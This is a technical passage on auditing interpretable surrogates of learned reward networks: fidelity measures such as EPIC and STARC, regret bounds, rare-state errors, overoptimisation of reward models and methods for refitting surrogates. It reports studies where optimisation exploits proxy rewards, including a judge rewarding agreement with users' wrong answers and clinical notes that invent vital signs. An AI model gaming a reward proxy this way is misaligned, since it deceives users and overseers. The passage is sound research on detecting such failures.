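Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for the surrogate instead of the best policy for the network. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the return it loses under the network is at most

16 × K × size of the network's reward × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

The size is a kind of average magnitude of the reward. K measures how well the reference distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make. If either policy makes some transition ten times as often as it appears in the reference distribution, K is at least 10. A uniform distribution covers every transition, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. Leaving out implausible transitions lowers K and tightens the limit.

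Skalse and colleagues accept a version of this result but object to measuring the loss against the size of the reward. A reward can be very large while almost none of it depends on what the agent does.

An invented game illustrates the objection. An agent presses a left or a right button, then receives +100 or −100 from a coin toss it can't influence. The network adds 1 for the left button, and the surrogate adds 1 for the right. EPIC's adjustment only subtracts a constant here. The coin toss causes almost all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. Yet an agent trained on the surrogate presses the wrong button every time and never earns the 1 point it controls. Gleave and colleagues' limit still holds, but only because it is so loose. The size of the reward is about 100, so the limit is at least 16 × 100 × 0.005 = 8, while the agent's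 choice is worth only 1.

Skalse and colleagues therefore ask a distance to satisfy a stricter condition, which they call soundness. Take any two policies for which the surrogate's return from the second is at least as high as its return from the first. Moving from the first policy to the second must then cost, under the network, at most

U × (best return − worst return) × distance

where both returns are the network's and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. The policies need not be optimal, so the condition also covers an agent whose training stops early. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance satisfies the condition and that EPIC fails it in every environment. In the coin game, VAL averages out the toss and leaves +½ for one button and −½ for the other, with the signs reversed between the two functions, so the STARC distance is 1.

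They also prove the converse, that a large STARC distance guarantees high regret for some change of policy. EPIC has no such guarantee, because two rewards can be at a positive EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can guarantee this for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one particular environment.

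The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. They prove that U exists, but a distance of 0.1 does not always correspond to the same loss. Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. None of the rewards came from a trained network or a surrogate. With comparable settings, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. Measuring length differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one choice of measure lowered the correlation for EPIC's adjustment to 0.052.

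Another experiment suggests caution about the raw numbers. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated distances between rewards on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 instead of 0 for a reward and a shaped copy of itself, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the reward and its negative. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but an auditor who saw 0.90 and had no shaped copy to compare it with would reject a perfect surrogate.

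### Comparing the policies that result

An auditor can also train one policy on the network and another on the surrogate, and compare what they do:

action agreement = share of test states in which both policies choose the same action

This treats every difference as equally serious, including a choice between two actions that are equally good. It also varies with the test states. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how far it can diverge from other measures. The experiment fitted trees of depth 2 to 9 to a mountain-car policy network, so it concerns surrogates of a policy and not of a reward. The researchers measured action agreement on a grid of 10,000 states. They also ran each policy from 400 starting states and compared the returns:

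value error = √(average of (network policy's return − tree's return)²) / largest return in absolute value

For ordinary trees, action agreement rose steadily with depth, but value error also rose slightly. Trees of depth 7 or more matched the network's average return or slightly exceeded it. An auditor who looked only at action agreement would choose the deepest tree, but would have no reason to prefer it based on value error. These measures may diverge because the grid weights all states equally, including those a good driver rarely visits.

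A policy trained on the surrogate may perform badly because training failed, not because the surrogate is bad. Gleave and colleagues point out that a policy can also perform well by luck when the surrogate is wrong. If the network ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst and the surrogate ranks them A, C, B, agents trained on either one go to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the surrogate goes to C, the worst outcome under the network.

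Regret under the network measures how much a difference between the policies costs:

regret = (best return − return of the surrogate's policy) / (best return − worst return)

All returns are computed with the network's reward. Under this measure, two equally good actions count as equal, and a rare mistake counts in proportion to the return it loses. In practice nobody knows the best possible return, so the auditor has to use the return of the best policy that training can find.

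| Measure | Shaped example (should match) | Coin game (should not match) |
|---|---|---|
| R² | −0.23 | 0.9999 |
| Rank correlation | −0.87 | 0.60 |
| Agreement on complete trajectories | 100% | 67% |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.005 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 1 |
| Action agreement | 100% | 0% |
| Regret under the network | 0% | 100% |

Regret is the most direct test of whether training on the surrogate would do harm, but it is a poor test of whether people can learn about the network by reading the surrogate. In the case of A, B and C, the regret is zero, but a reader would still be wrong about which outcome the network scores lowest. STARC would detect that error because it takes all policies into account. Regret also doesn't reveal faults in the network, since a surrogate has zero regret if it leads an agent into exactly the behaviour that a faulty network rewards.

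### High scores that leave out what matters

A surrogate can have a good fidelity score and still lose what makes the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to its outputs. This linear surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67. The network's R² was 0.09 higher than the ordinary linear model's, and the 8% of variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate missed could include nearly all of that advantage.

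The surrogate did much worse than the ordinary linear model, which is odd. If both are least-squares fits to the same sample, the surrogate can do worse on that sample only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear pattern. Some of the gap may therefore come from a fault in the network that the surrogate copied correctly.

In Eshbaugh's housing data, fidelity and accuracy did not always change together. The network was trained on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about the same there as among the richest 10%, with an R² near 0.65, but its typical error on house prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller among the richest. Among the poorest 10%, fidelity fell to 0.29. These models predict prices, and nobody optimised against them, but a reward surrogate's fidelity could likewise stay the same in a new region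 while the network's accuracy changes.

High fidelity may also require a surrogate that people can't read. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, fitted surrogates to six neural networks that score school essays. Like a chatbot's reward model, an essay scorer learns from human judgements to score a text. Each essay had 61 measured features, such as sentence length and word overlap between neighbouring sentences.

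| Surrogate | R² with the network |
|---|---|
| Six averages of related features, chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Averages of features that vary together | 0.26–0.55 |
| Statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 0.81–0.95 |

The forest's scores come from held-out essays, while the others come from the essays used for fitting, so the forest's real lead is probably larger. But a person can't read a forest of 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep, so Hemenway and Wolfe had to summarise it with a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to its predictions. The summary is a further approximation, and the forest's R² doesn't measure the summary's fidelity. An R² of 0.81 also leaves a typical error of 44% of the standard deviation of the network's scores, and 0.95 leaves 22%.

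In the summary, features that matched the scoring guide accounted for only 12% to 18% of the leading features' importance for the networks that scored grammar and mechanics. These networks may have relied on broad qualities such as length and cohesion. Or the 61 features may have measured grammar too crudely, or the researcher who matched features to the guide may have left some out. The fidelity score can't separate these explanations, and Hemenway and Wolfe say that their analysis can't either.

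### Testing outputs, reasons and mechanisms separately

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, propose separate tests for separate claims. Their stand-ins are open language models used to study closed ones, so they are neither small nor readable, but the tests can carry over. In the formulas below, r² is the squared correlation and "score" is the log-odds that a model gives to one answer over another:

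output fidelity = r²(stand-in's score, target's score)

attribution fidelity = r²(change in stand-in's score, change in target's score)

The changes come from deleting one piece of the input at a time. A third test compares the internals of the surrogate and the reward network, and a fourth checks whether the surrogate's internals predict how the reward network responds to deletions.

On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the median output fidelity across pairs of models was 0.72. Median attribution fidelity was 0.45 when the researchers deleted sentences and 0.17 when they deleted single words. Models that gave similar answers often depended on different parts of the text. The models' attention, a measure of which words they weight most, could also mislead, because it matched with a median of 0.90 but explained almost none of another model's response to deletions.

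The gap between outputs and attributions arises partly because every question has a yes or no answer, so models that merely answer correctly will have correlated scores. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the order reversed. Output fidelity fell to about 0.2, while attribution fidelity was above 0.5.

Reward surrogates can get the same unearned credit. On the cart and pole, a tree that only separates fallen poles from upright ones will correlate well with the network over all states, however poorly it matches the network within each group. A chatbot's reward model may give different average scores to different prompts, but training a chatbot depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing R² removes that credit. VAL does this for a model that scores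 each response once.

The attribution test is easy to run on a reward network. The auditor changes one input, such as the cart's position, and compares the change in the network's reward with the change in the surrogate's. In Michaud and colleagues' grid, deleting the goal would have distinguished the network from a tree that had learned the true rule. The test of internals can't be applied directly to a tree, because a tree has no layers to compare with the network's. A high score on outputs and attributions therefore supports claims about what the network responds to, but doesn't show how it computes the response.

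### What a fidelity report should state

A fidelity score means little unless the reader knows the reference distribution. The report should give the source and number of the test transitions and confirm that they were not used to fit the surrogate. It should also give the largest errors found and separate scores for regions that matter, such as the edge of the track. Where possible, the test set should include transitions from policies trained on the network and on the surrogate, since Gleave and colleagues' limit is tightest when the reference distribution resembles the transitions those policies produce.

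The report should say how the measure handles shaping and scale. For EPIC, it should give the distributions of states and actions used for the averages, and for DARD, the transition model. For STARC, it should give the environment, the discount, the fixed policy used to compute V and the way length is measured. Scoring a shaped copy of the network and the network's negative in the same way would show what scores a perfect and a reversed surrogate get under the same sampling noise.

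A fidelity report should state exactly what was tested. If people read only the most probable path of a soft tree, the score has to be for that path. If they read a ranking of features from a forest, the forest's R² isn't enough. The report should give the surrogate's size alongside its score and show how much surrogates fitted to different samples vary. For attribution tests, it should list the inputs that were changed. Where human labels exist, it should give separate figures for the network's and the surrogate's accuracy against them.

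For the cart and pole, such a report might give a STARC distance from the network of 0.05 for a four-leaf tree and 0.03 for a shaped copy of the network, both measured on 20,000 new transitions from random play. It might also give the tree's distance when the cart is near the edge, 0.60, and show that moving the cart out of bounds changes the tree's reward but not the network's. A reader who saw only the 0.05 would wrongly conclude from the tree that the network penalises leaving the track.

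## Disagreement in the states an optimised policy reaches

A fidelity score is an average over a reference distribution, but an agent in training seeks out the states with the highest reward. If those states are rare in the reference distribution, a surrogate can be badly wrong about them and still score well.

Suppose a network's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one state that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference distribution and has a reward of 5. Suppose also that a surrogate gives this state 0.5 but matches the network exactly everywhere else. The mean squared error is 4.5² / 10,000, or about 0.002, and the variance of the network's rewards is about 0.085, so R² is about 0.976.

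An agent trained on the network will go to the rare state and stay there, if the environment allows it. The surrogate underestimates the network's reward by 4.5 at every step spent there. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 500 under the network but only 50 under the surrogate. A reader of the surrogate would expect the agent to settle in a state with a reward near 1, for a return near 100.

A random test can easily miss the problem. A sample of 1,000 transitions leaves out the rare state 90% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 leaves it out 37% of the time. When the state is missing, the surrogate's R² is 1.

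The direction of the error also matters. If the surrogate assigned a state a reward of 5 and the network assigned it 0.5, an agent trained on the surrogate would seek out that state, while one trained on the network would have no reason to.

### A limit based on the largest error

A limit on the largest error does give a guarantee. Suppose the two rewards differ by at most ε on every transition. Any policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most

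ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Write N(π) and S(π) for the returns of a policy π under the network and the surrogate. Let n be the best policy for the network and s the best policy for the surrogate. An agent that follows s instead of n loses, under the network,

N(n) − N(s) = [N(n) − S(n)] + [S(n) − S(s)] + [S(s) − N(s)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy beats s under the surrogate. Each of the other two is at most ε / (1 − γ), so

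loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is 2% of the highest possible return. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) also gives an upper bound on this loss for any two rewards in a finite environment.

No smaller limit holds in general. If the network assigns a reward of 0.52 to one state and 0.50 to another, and the surrogate assigns 0.51 to both, an agent trained on the surrogate may settle in the worse state. It then loses 0.02 per step, for a total loss of 2.

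In the rare-state example, ε is 4.5 and the limit is 900, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 500. But the equation also shows that the errors that matter are those that lower the surrogate's return along n or raise it along s. An auditor who can train both policies can measure these errors on the states those policies visit and ignore the rest. If training stops short of the best policy for the surrogate, the shortfall adds to the possible loss.

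### Low average error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked what a low average error guarantees. They measured the difference between the learned and true rewards as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

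Any distribution that covers every combination of state and action is safe if ε is small enough. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest combination) × L

The true threshold is at most √2 times higher. For example, if there are 10,000 equally common combinations whose true rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent can repeat any of them forever, keeping regret below one half requires an average error below 0.000035. An average error of about 0.00005 can already cause that much regret, because if the learned reward raises a single combination from 0.5 to just above 1, the agent will choose it and lose half of the achievable return.

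Engineers usually fix an acceptable error ε in advance, and many data distributions are then unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the data give a total probability below ε to everything that policy does, because a learned reward can be hugely wrong there and match the true reward everywhere else. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and no two of them overlap, no distribution is safe, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With ε at 1%, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. There are many such odd styles, and the training data will contain almost nothing in at least one of them.

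The theorems hold for any pair of reward functions, so they apply to a surrogate and a network. The roles of the two functions in the theorems depend on which one the agent trains on.

| | Agent trained on the surrogate | Agent trained on the network |
|---|---|---|
| In place of the true reward | Network | Surrogate |
| In place of the learned reward | Surrogate | Network |
| Meaning of high regret | The agent does badly under the network | The agent's behaviour looks bad to someone who trusts the surrogate |

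The guarantee for small ε holds unchanged in both cases, because it covers every possible learned reward. The negative results show only that some bad learned reward exists, so whether they apply depends on which rewards are possible in each case. If the agent trains on the surrogate, the bad reward would have to be a small tree or formula that matches the network nearly everywhere and fails along one bad policy. A tree with 20 leaves may be unable to represent such a reward. If the agent trains on the network, the bad reward is itself a network, which can easily contain an isolated spike, as in the rare-state example, where the agent's regret under the surrogate is about one half. The negative results are therefore a greater concern when people use a surrogate to explain a network than when they use it to train an agent.

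A guarantee relating the surrogate to the network doesn't by itself extend to the true reward, because the network's own error must be added, as with EPIC distances.

An auditor can query the network freely, so distillation makes it easier to lower ε and to raise the probability of the rarest combination. But with a billion combinations, the rarest can't have a probability above one in a billion. Fluri and colleagues also derive linear conditions that decide exactly whether a distribution is safe, but computing them requires the true reward, the environment's dynamics and the policies with high regret. In distillation, the network takes the place of the true reward and anyone can query it, but the other two requirements still restrict the test to small environments.

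For continuous states, a guarantee requires more than coverage. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks to zero along with the EPIC distance if the reference distribution has a positive minimum density everywhere and both rewards have a limited slope. A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so the result doesn't apply to trees.

These results all describe the worst case. Fluri and colleagues treat the training method as a black box and don't consider how likely it is to produce the bad reward. They note in their summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how much of the trouble in practice comes from the failures they describe.

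### Keeping the policy close to a reference

Engineers who train chatbots usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's choices, of log(new probability / reference probability). Training then maximises

average reward − KL / β

A larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each choice by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

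Suppose the agent makes one choice, the reference policy picks states at the frequencies in the rare-state example, and the agent trains on the reward network.

| β | Share of choices in the rare state | Surrogate's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.4 |

The penalty works well at β = 1 and hardly at all at β = 3. A surrogate that does well when tested under a strong penalty could become useless if an engineer then weakens the penalty slightly.

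Fluri and colleagues find the same weakness in the general case. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already the best that the penalty allows, a small enough ε guarantees only that the trained policy does better than the reference policy. The data are still unsafe if they give too little probability to the actions of the worst policy. For chatbots trained with a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has one bad answer that the reference policy is very unlikely to give. Fluri and colleagues expect this to hold for real language models, which give tiny probabilities to most possible answers. An engineer who distils a reward model on the reference policy's answers will also hardly ever sample these bad answers.

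### Small reward models that learn from a large one

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how accurate a learned reward remains under optimisation, in an experiment close to distillation. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the score that the large model gave its responses. The small models were in effect copies of a reward network, although people could not interpret them and they learned from comparisons instead of scores.

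The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. One of the methods of optimisation was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the large model's score followed

score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the large model's score as stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

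Some errors don't make the score fall. Suppose the network's reward equals the surrogate's plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. A formula that Gao and colleagues use for noisy rewards then implies that selecting states whose network reward is 10 points above average raises the surrogate's average by 10 × R², or 9 points if R² is 0.9. Someone reading this surrogate would slightly underestimate the agent's reward but would be right about the direction in which the agent will move. Gao and colleagues point out that this type of noise can't produce a decline, so their small models must also have made errors of another kind.

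They also found weak evidence that small models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data. Average fidelity may therefore be a fair way to choose between surrogates of the same type, but it is riskier for choosing between a tree and a formula, which can agree on the data and behave very differently elsewhere.

More data help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the gain in the judge's score grows roughly as

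√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineer allows. The law fitted their results with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. A response that the reference policy gives once in M samples shows why log M appears. The data will contain it about once, and a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log M from the reference policy. Beyond that distance, the policy can concentrate on responses that the data don't cover.

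A distiller can use a very large number of comparisons, M, but increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The theory behind the law treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a model can't learn about one response from another. Real surrogates generalise between inputs, which can make them more or less accurate.

### How trees and formulas behave outside the data

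A surrogate's form determines its output where it had no fitting data. Suppose a network's reward is 0.1x² for x between 0 and 3, the range of the fitting data. Many networks are built from piecewise linear units, so their rewards follow straight lines far from the data. Suppose this network's reward continues in a straight line beyond 3, with the slope it has there, 0.6.

| Model | R² for x from 0 to 3 | Reward at x = 3 | Reward at x = 30 |
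|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.90 | 17.1 |
| Formula, 0.1x² | 1.00 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Best straight line | 0.94 | 0.75 | 8.85 |
| Tree with six equal leaves | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The formula fits the data perfectly but has the largest error at 30. The tree gives the same value for every input beyond its last threshold. The straight line fits the data worst, and it has the smallest error outside the data only because this network happens to continue in a straight line.

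The largest error isn't always the most harmful. If an agent can raise x without penalty, both the network and the formula reward it most for raising x as far as it can, so the formula predicts the agent's behaviour correctly despite being wrong by 73. The tree's reward doesn't increase beyond 2.5, where its last leaf begins, so someone who reads the tree will not expect the agent to go to 30. If raising x carries a penalty of 1 per unit, the reward at 30 outweighs the penalty under the formula but not under the network, and the two lead to opposite behaviour.

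A tree's flatness partly protects an agent that trains on the surrogate. The tree cannot give a state outside the data more reward than its best leaf does, whereas a formula can give an unseen state an enormous reward. Kalra and Brown's soft trees have the same upper limit because they output an average over leaves. But the last leaf has no outer boundary, so if it has the highest reward, the agent has no incentive to stay at x = 3 instead of moving out to x = 30, where the network may give low rewards.

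### Refitting on the states a policy visits

People who train agents to imitate an expert have long faced a similar problem. According to *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a student that makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the expert's states can lose up to T²ε over T steps. For T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the loss can reach 40. At each step, the student has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step.

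DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) reduces this problem by training the student on states it reaches itself. In each round, the student runs its current policy, the expert gives the right action for each state the student reached, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the training data gradually come to match the states the student meets.

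VIPER, the 2018 method of Bastani and colleagues, adapts DAgger to decision trees. It resamples the data so that each state counts in proportion to

expert's expected return from the state − return after the worst action there

VIPER gives much more weight to a state in which one wrong push drops the pole than to one in which any action will do. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, notes that VIPER keeps the best tree from all its rounds. VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

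A similar loop for a reward surrogate would have four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to the network's rewards on the reference distribution.
2. Train one agent on the network and another on the surrogate.
3. Run the network on the transitions that both agents make.
4. Add those transitions to the data, refit the surrogate, and train a new agent on it, until the errors on new transitions are small.

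The agent trained on the network finds states that the surrogate underrates, and the agent trained on the surrogate finds states that the surrogate overrates. In the rare-state example, one round would be enough, because the agent trained on the network would spend nearly all its time in the rare state and supply thousands of copies of it. Each round takes more computation than a round of DAgger, though, because it has to train an agent, while DAgger only has to run the student.

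The results for policies suggest three reasons to be cautious about refitting. First, DAgger's guarantee requires a learning algorithm that no one has for decision trees, so VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), relies on a heuristic. Second, refitting can't overcome the limits of a small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) observes that VIPER's policies perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the expert well. Third, Li and colleagues warn that the added states can change the tree's structure even though the expert would never visit some of them. If a reward tree has only 20 leaves, using some for newly found regions means fewer for the states that matter most of the time.

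A distilled model can also perform well without being faithful to the original. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER's weights favour a high return over agreement with the expert. In one StarCraft II battle, the success rate of VIPER's explanations fell to about 40%. Their method subtracts a penalty for disagreeing with the expert, and they report that it improves both consistency and performance. The equivalent mistake with a reward surrogate would be to stop refitting it as soon as agents trained on it do well, because it may still mislead people about the network.

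### Searching for the largest disagreement

An auditor can also send an agent to look for the disagreement. Let A be the highest return that any policy can earn when its reward is the network's minus the surrogate's, and let B be the highest return when its reward is the surrogate's minus the network's. From the equation for the loss,

loss ≤ A + B

In the rare-state example, A is about 450 and B is 0 if the agent can reach the rare state at once. An agent trained on the surrogate would lose about 400, so this limit is much closer than the 900 obtained from the largest single error. Potential shaping does not change the limit, because for a given starting state it adds the same amount to A as it takes from B. The auditor has to bring the two rewards to the same scale first, because the limit depends on scale.

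Unlike a solver that checks all possible inputs, the agent can only find disagreements in states that it can reach. This avoids spending effort on impossible states, such as a cart in two places at once, but the result is weaker because training may not find the best policies. The measured A and B may therefore be too low, and a search that finds no disagreement doesn't prove that none exists. The rare state is hard to find because the two rewards agree everywhere else, so nothing guides the searching agent towards it. An agent trained on the network may also miss it, in which case the error does no harm yet, but a more capable agent could reach it later.

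### Labelling the outputs that optimisation favours

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied which outputs to label when correct labels are scarce. They use a language model as a judge, a cheap proxy for expert opinion. Experts label a few outputs, an engineer corrects the judge to fit those labels, and training then optimises a second language model against the corrected judge. People often label outputs sampled from the second model before optimisation. If the judge overrates only outputs that the model rarely produces at that stage, the labelled sample will seldom include one.

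Their alternative, envelope sampling, considers all the rewards within a set distance of the judge. It weights each output by the highest probability that a model optimised on any of those rewards would give that output, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In practice, the method draws outputs from a model optimised against the original judge and more often accepts those with low probability under that model.

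In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to each of 58 trivia questions, and a language model then answered wrongly 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. Dandapanthula and colleagues then corrected the judge on every answer they had labelled and calculated the error rate after optimising against it again.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error rate after 256 labels | Draws needed to cover all 116 answers |
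|---|---|---|
| Model before optimisation | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Model optimised against the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Another test used notes on doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. Before optimisation, 1.6% of the notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After optimisation, the share rose to 19.8% when the judge was corrected on eight notes from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when it was corrected on eight envelope samples. Another AI model, not a doctor, rated the quality of the notes.

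Most of the benefit comes from sampling after optimisation instead of before it. In a shorter run of the notes test, severe inventions appeared in 29 of 192 notes with labels from the original model, 4 with the envelope and 1 with plain samples from the optimised model. The envelope did much better than plain samples in a simulation with four bad states, to which the judge gave rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimised model concentrated on the highest-reward state, so its samples rarely included the other three. Refitting a reward surrogate on the states of a single trained agent could fail in the same way, by correcting the largest error but leaving the second largest for the next agent to find.

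The theorem behind the method applies directly to distillation, with the network in place of expert opinion and the surrogate in place of the corrected judge. Counting the KL penalty, an agent trained on the surrogate loses at most

(β / 2) × coverage factor × variance of the surrogate's error

The variance is over the sampling distribution. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under an optimised policy to its probability under the sampling distribution. The policies considered are those optimised for the network, the surrogate and every weighted average of the two. In the rare-state example with β = 3, sampling from the reference distribution gives a factor of about 9,800.

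The saving in labels matters less for distillation, because 14,000 queries to a network take almost no compute. But the choice of sampling distribution still matters for a state that appears once in a billion samples. The envelope also needs a figure for how far the surrogate can be from the network. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that people typically can't verify such an assumption when the target is human opinion. When the target is a network, people can measure the distance on as many states as they like, but a random sample can miss the same rare states.

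## Training the agent on the surrogate

A surrogate tree or formula distilled from a reward network may mislead people about what the agent optimises. An engineer can avoid this by discarding the network after distillation and training the agent on the surrogate instead. The agent's reward is then exactly the one people read, even if the surrogate differs from the network.

Rudin's objection to explanations no longer applies when the agent is trained on the surrogate itself. The surrogate then resembles a reward that is interpretable by design, except that a network supplied its labels. Only the reward becomes transparent. The agent's policy is usually still a neural network, so people who know what the agent is rewarded for may still fail to predict what it will do. The engineer also has to train the agent on the exact form that people read, which for a soft tree is the single most probable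 path.

### Errors that become incentives

When the agent trains on the surrogate, the surrogate's errors also change the agent's behavior. Suppose the leaf with the highest reward in a tree covers 100 equally common states, and the network gives 90 of them a reward of 1 and the other 10 a reward of 0. The leaf's reward is the average, 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 90 good states. If the 10 bad ones are easier to reach, the agent will settle there, receiving 0.9 per step from the tree when the network would give it 0.

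Fidelity to the network therefore still matters for performance, and the network has faults of its own. Let t, n and s be the best policies for the true reward, the network and the surrogate, and write T(π) for the true return of a policy π. Then

T(t) − T(s) = [T(t) − T(n)] + [T(n) − T(s)]

The left side is the regret of the surrogate's policy against the true reward. On the right, the first bracket is the loss from relying on the network, and the second is the further loss from replacing the network with the surrogate.

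In the worst case, the errors add up. If the network is within 0.02 of the true reward on every transition and the surrogate is within 0.01 of the network, the surrogate can be off from the true reward by up to 0.03. With γ = 0.99, the limit based on the largest error rises from 4 to 6.

The second bracket can also be negative. If the network gives a reward of 5 to a rare state whose correct reward is 0.5, an agent trained on the network may settle there. A small tree that averages this state with thousands of ordinary ones removes the incentive. But the same averaging would erase a correct reward for a rare state, and the engineer can't tell from the network's outputs alone which has happened.

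### Flat rewards and slow learning

A surrogate can have the right optimal policy and still be hard to learn from. For example, an agent might start on square 1 of a five-square corridor and try to move left or right at each step. It stays in place if it hits a wall, and its reward depends on the square where it ends the step.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
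| Two-leaf tree | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |

The tree splits between squares 4 and 5, which gives the smallest error, and has an R² of 0.92 over the five squares. The best policy under both rewards is to keep moving right, so the tree's regret under the network is zero.

An agent trained on the network earns more for moving right than for moving left from the first step. With the tree, every move among the first four squares earns 0.15, so the agent has to find square 5 by chance. Moving at random, it takes 20 steps on average instead of 4. In a corridor of 101 squares, it would take 10,100 steps instead of 100. If every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, making 20 correct moves in a row would take about two million steps. A simple learner also has to reach the last square more than once, because the first visit raises its estimate only for the square next to it, and it needs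 more visits to raise the estimates for earlier squares.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for language models. They consider V, the variance of the reward over the responses that the model currently tends to give. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / V^(1/3)

If V falls to a thousandth of its value, this lower limit on the time increases tenfold. Training on a reward that ranks every pair of responses correctly can therefore be slower than training on a much less accurate one. The proof of this comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, but Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory.

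Trees are especially prone to this problem. If all of a model's likely responses fall into one leaf, V is zero, and rescaling the rewards doesn't help. V also depends on the policy, so a tree that is useless to a beginner can still be informative to a more skilled agent. In the corridor, an agent that starts on square 4 has an even chance of finding the high reward on its first move. Kalra and Brown suspected that flat regions like these were why agents did worse when trained on a soft tree's single path.

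### Sparse rewards that still guide the agent

An engineer can restore the guidance with potential shaping. If the potential in the corridor is 0.1 times the square's number and γ is 0.99, a step right from square 2 earns about 0.25 and a step left about 0.05. The best policy stays the same. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches for a readable potential by fitting a symbolic formula to demonstrations of robot tasks.

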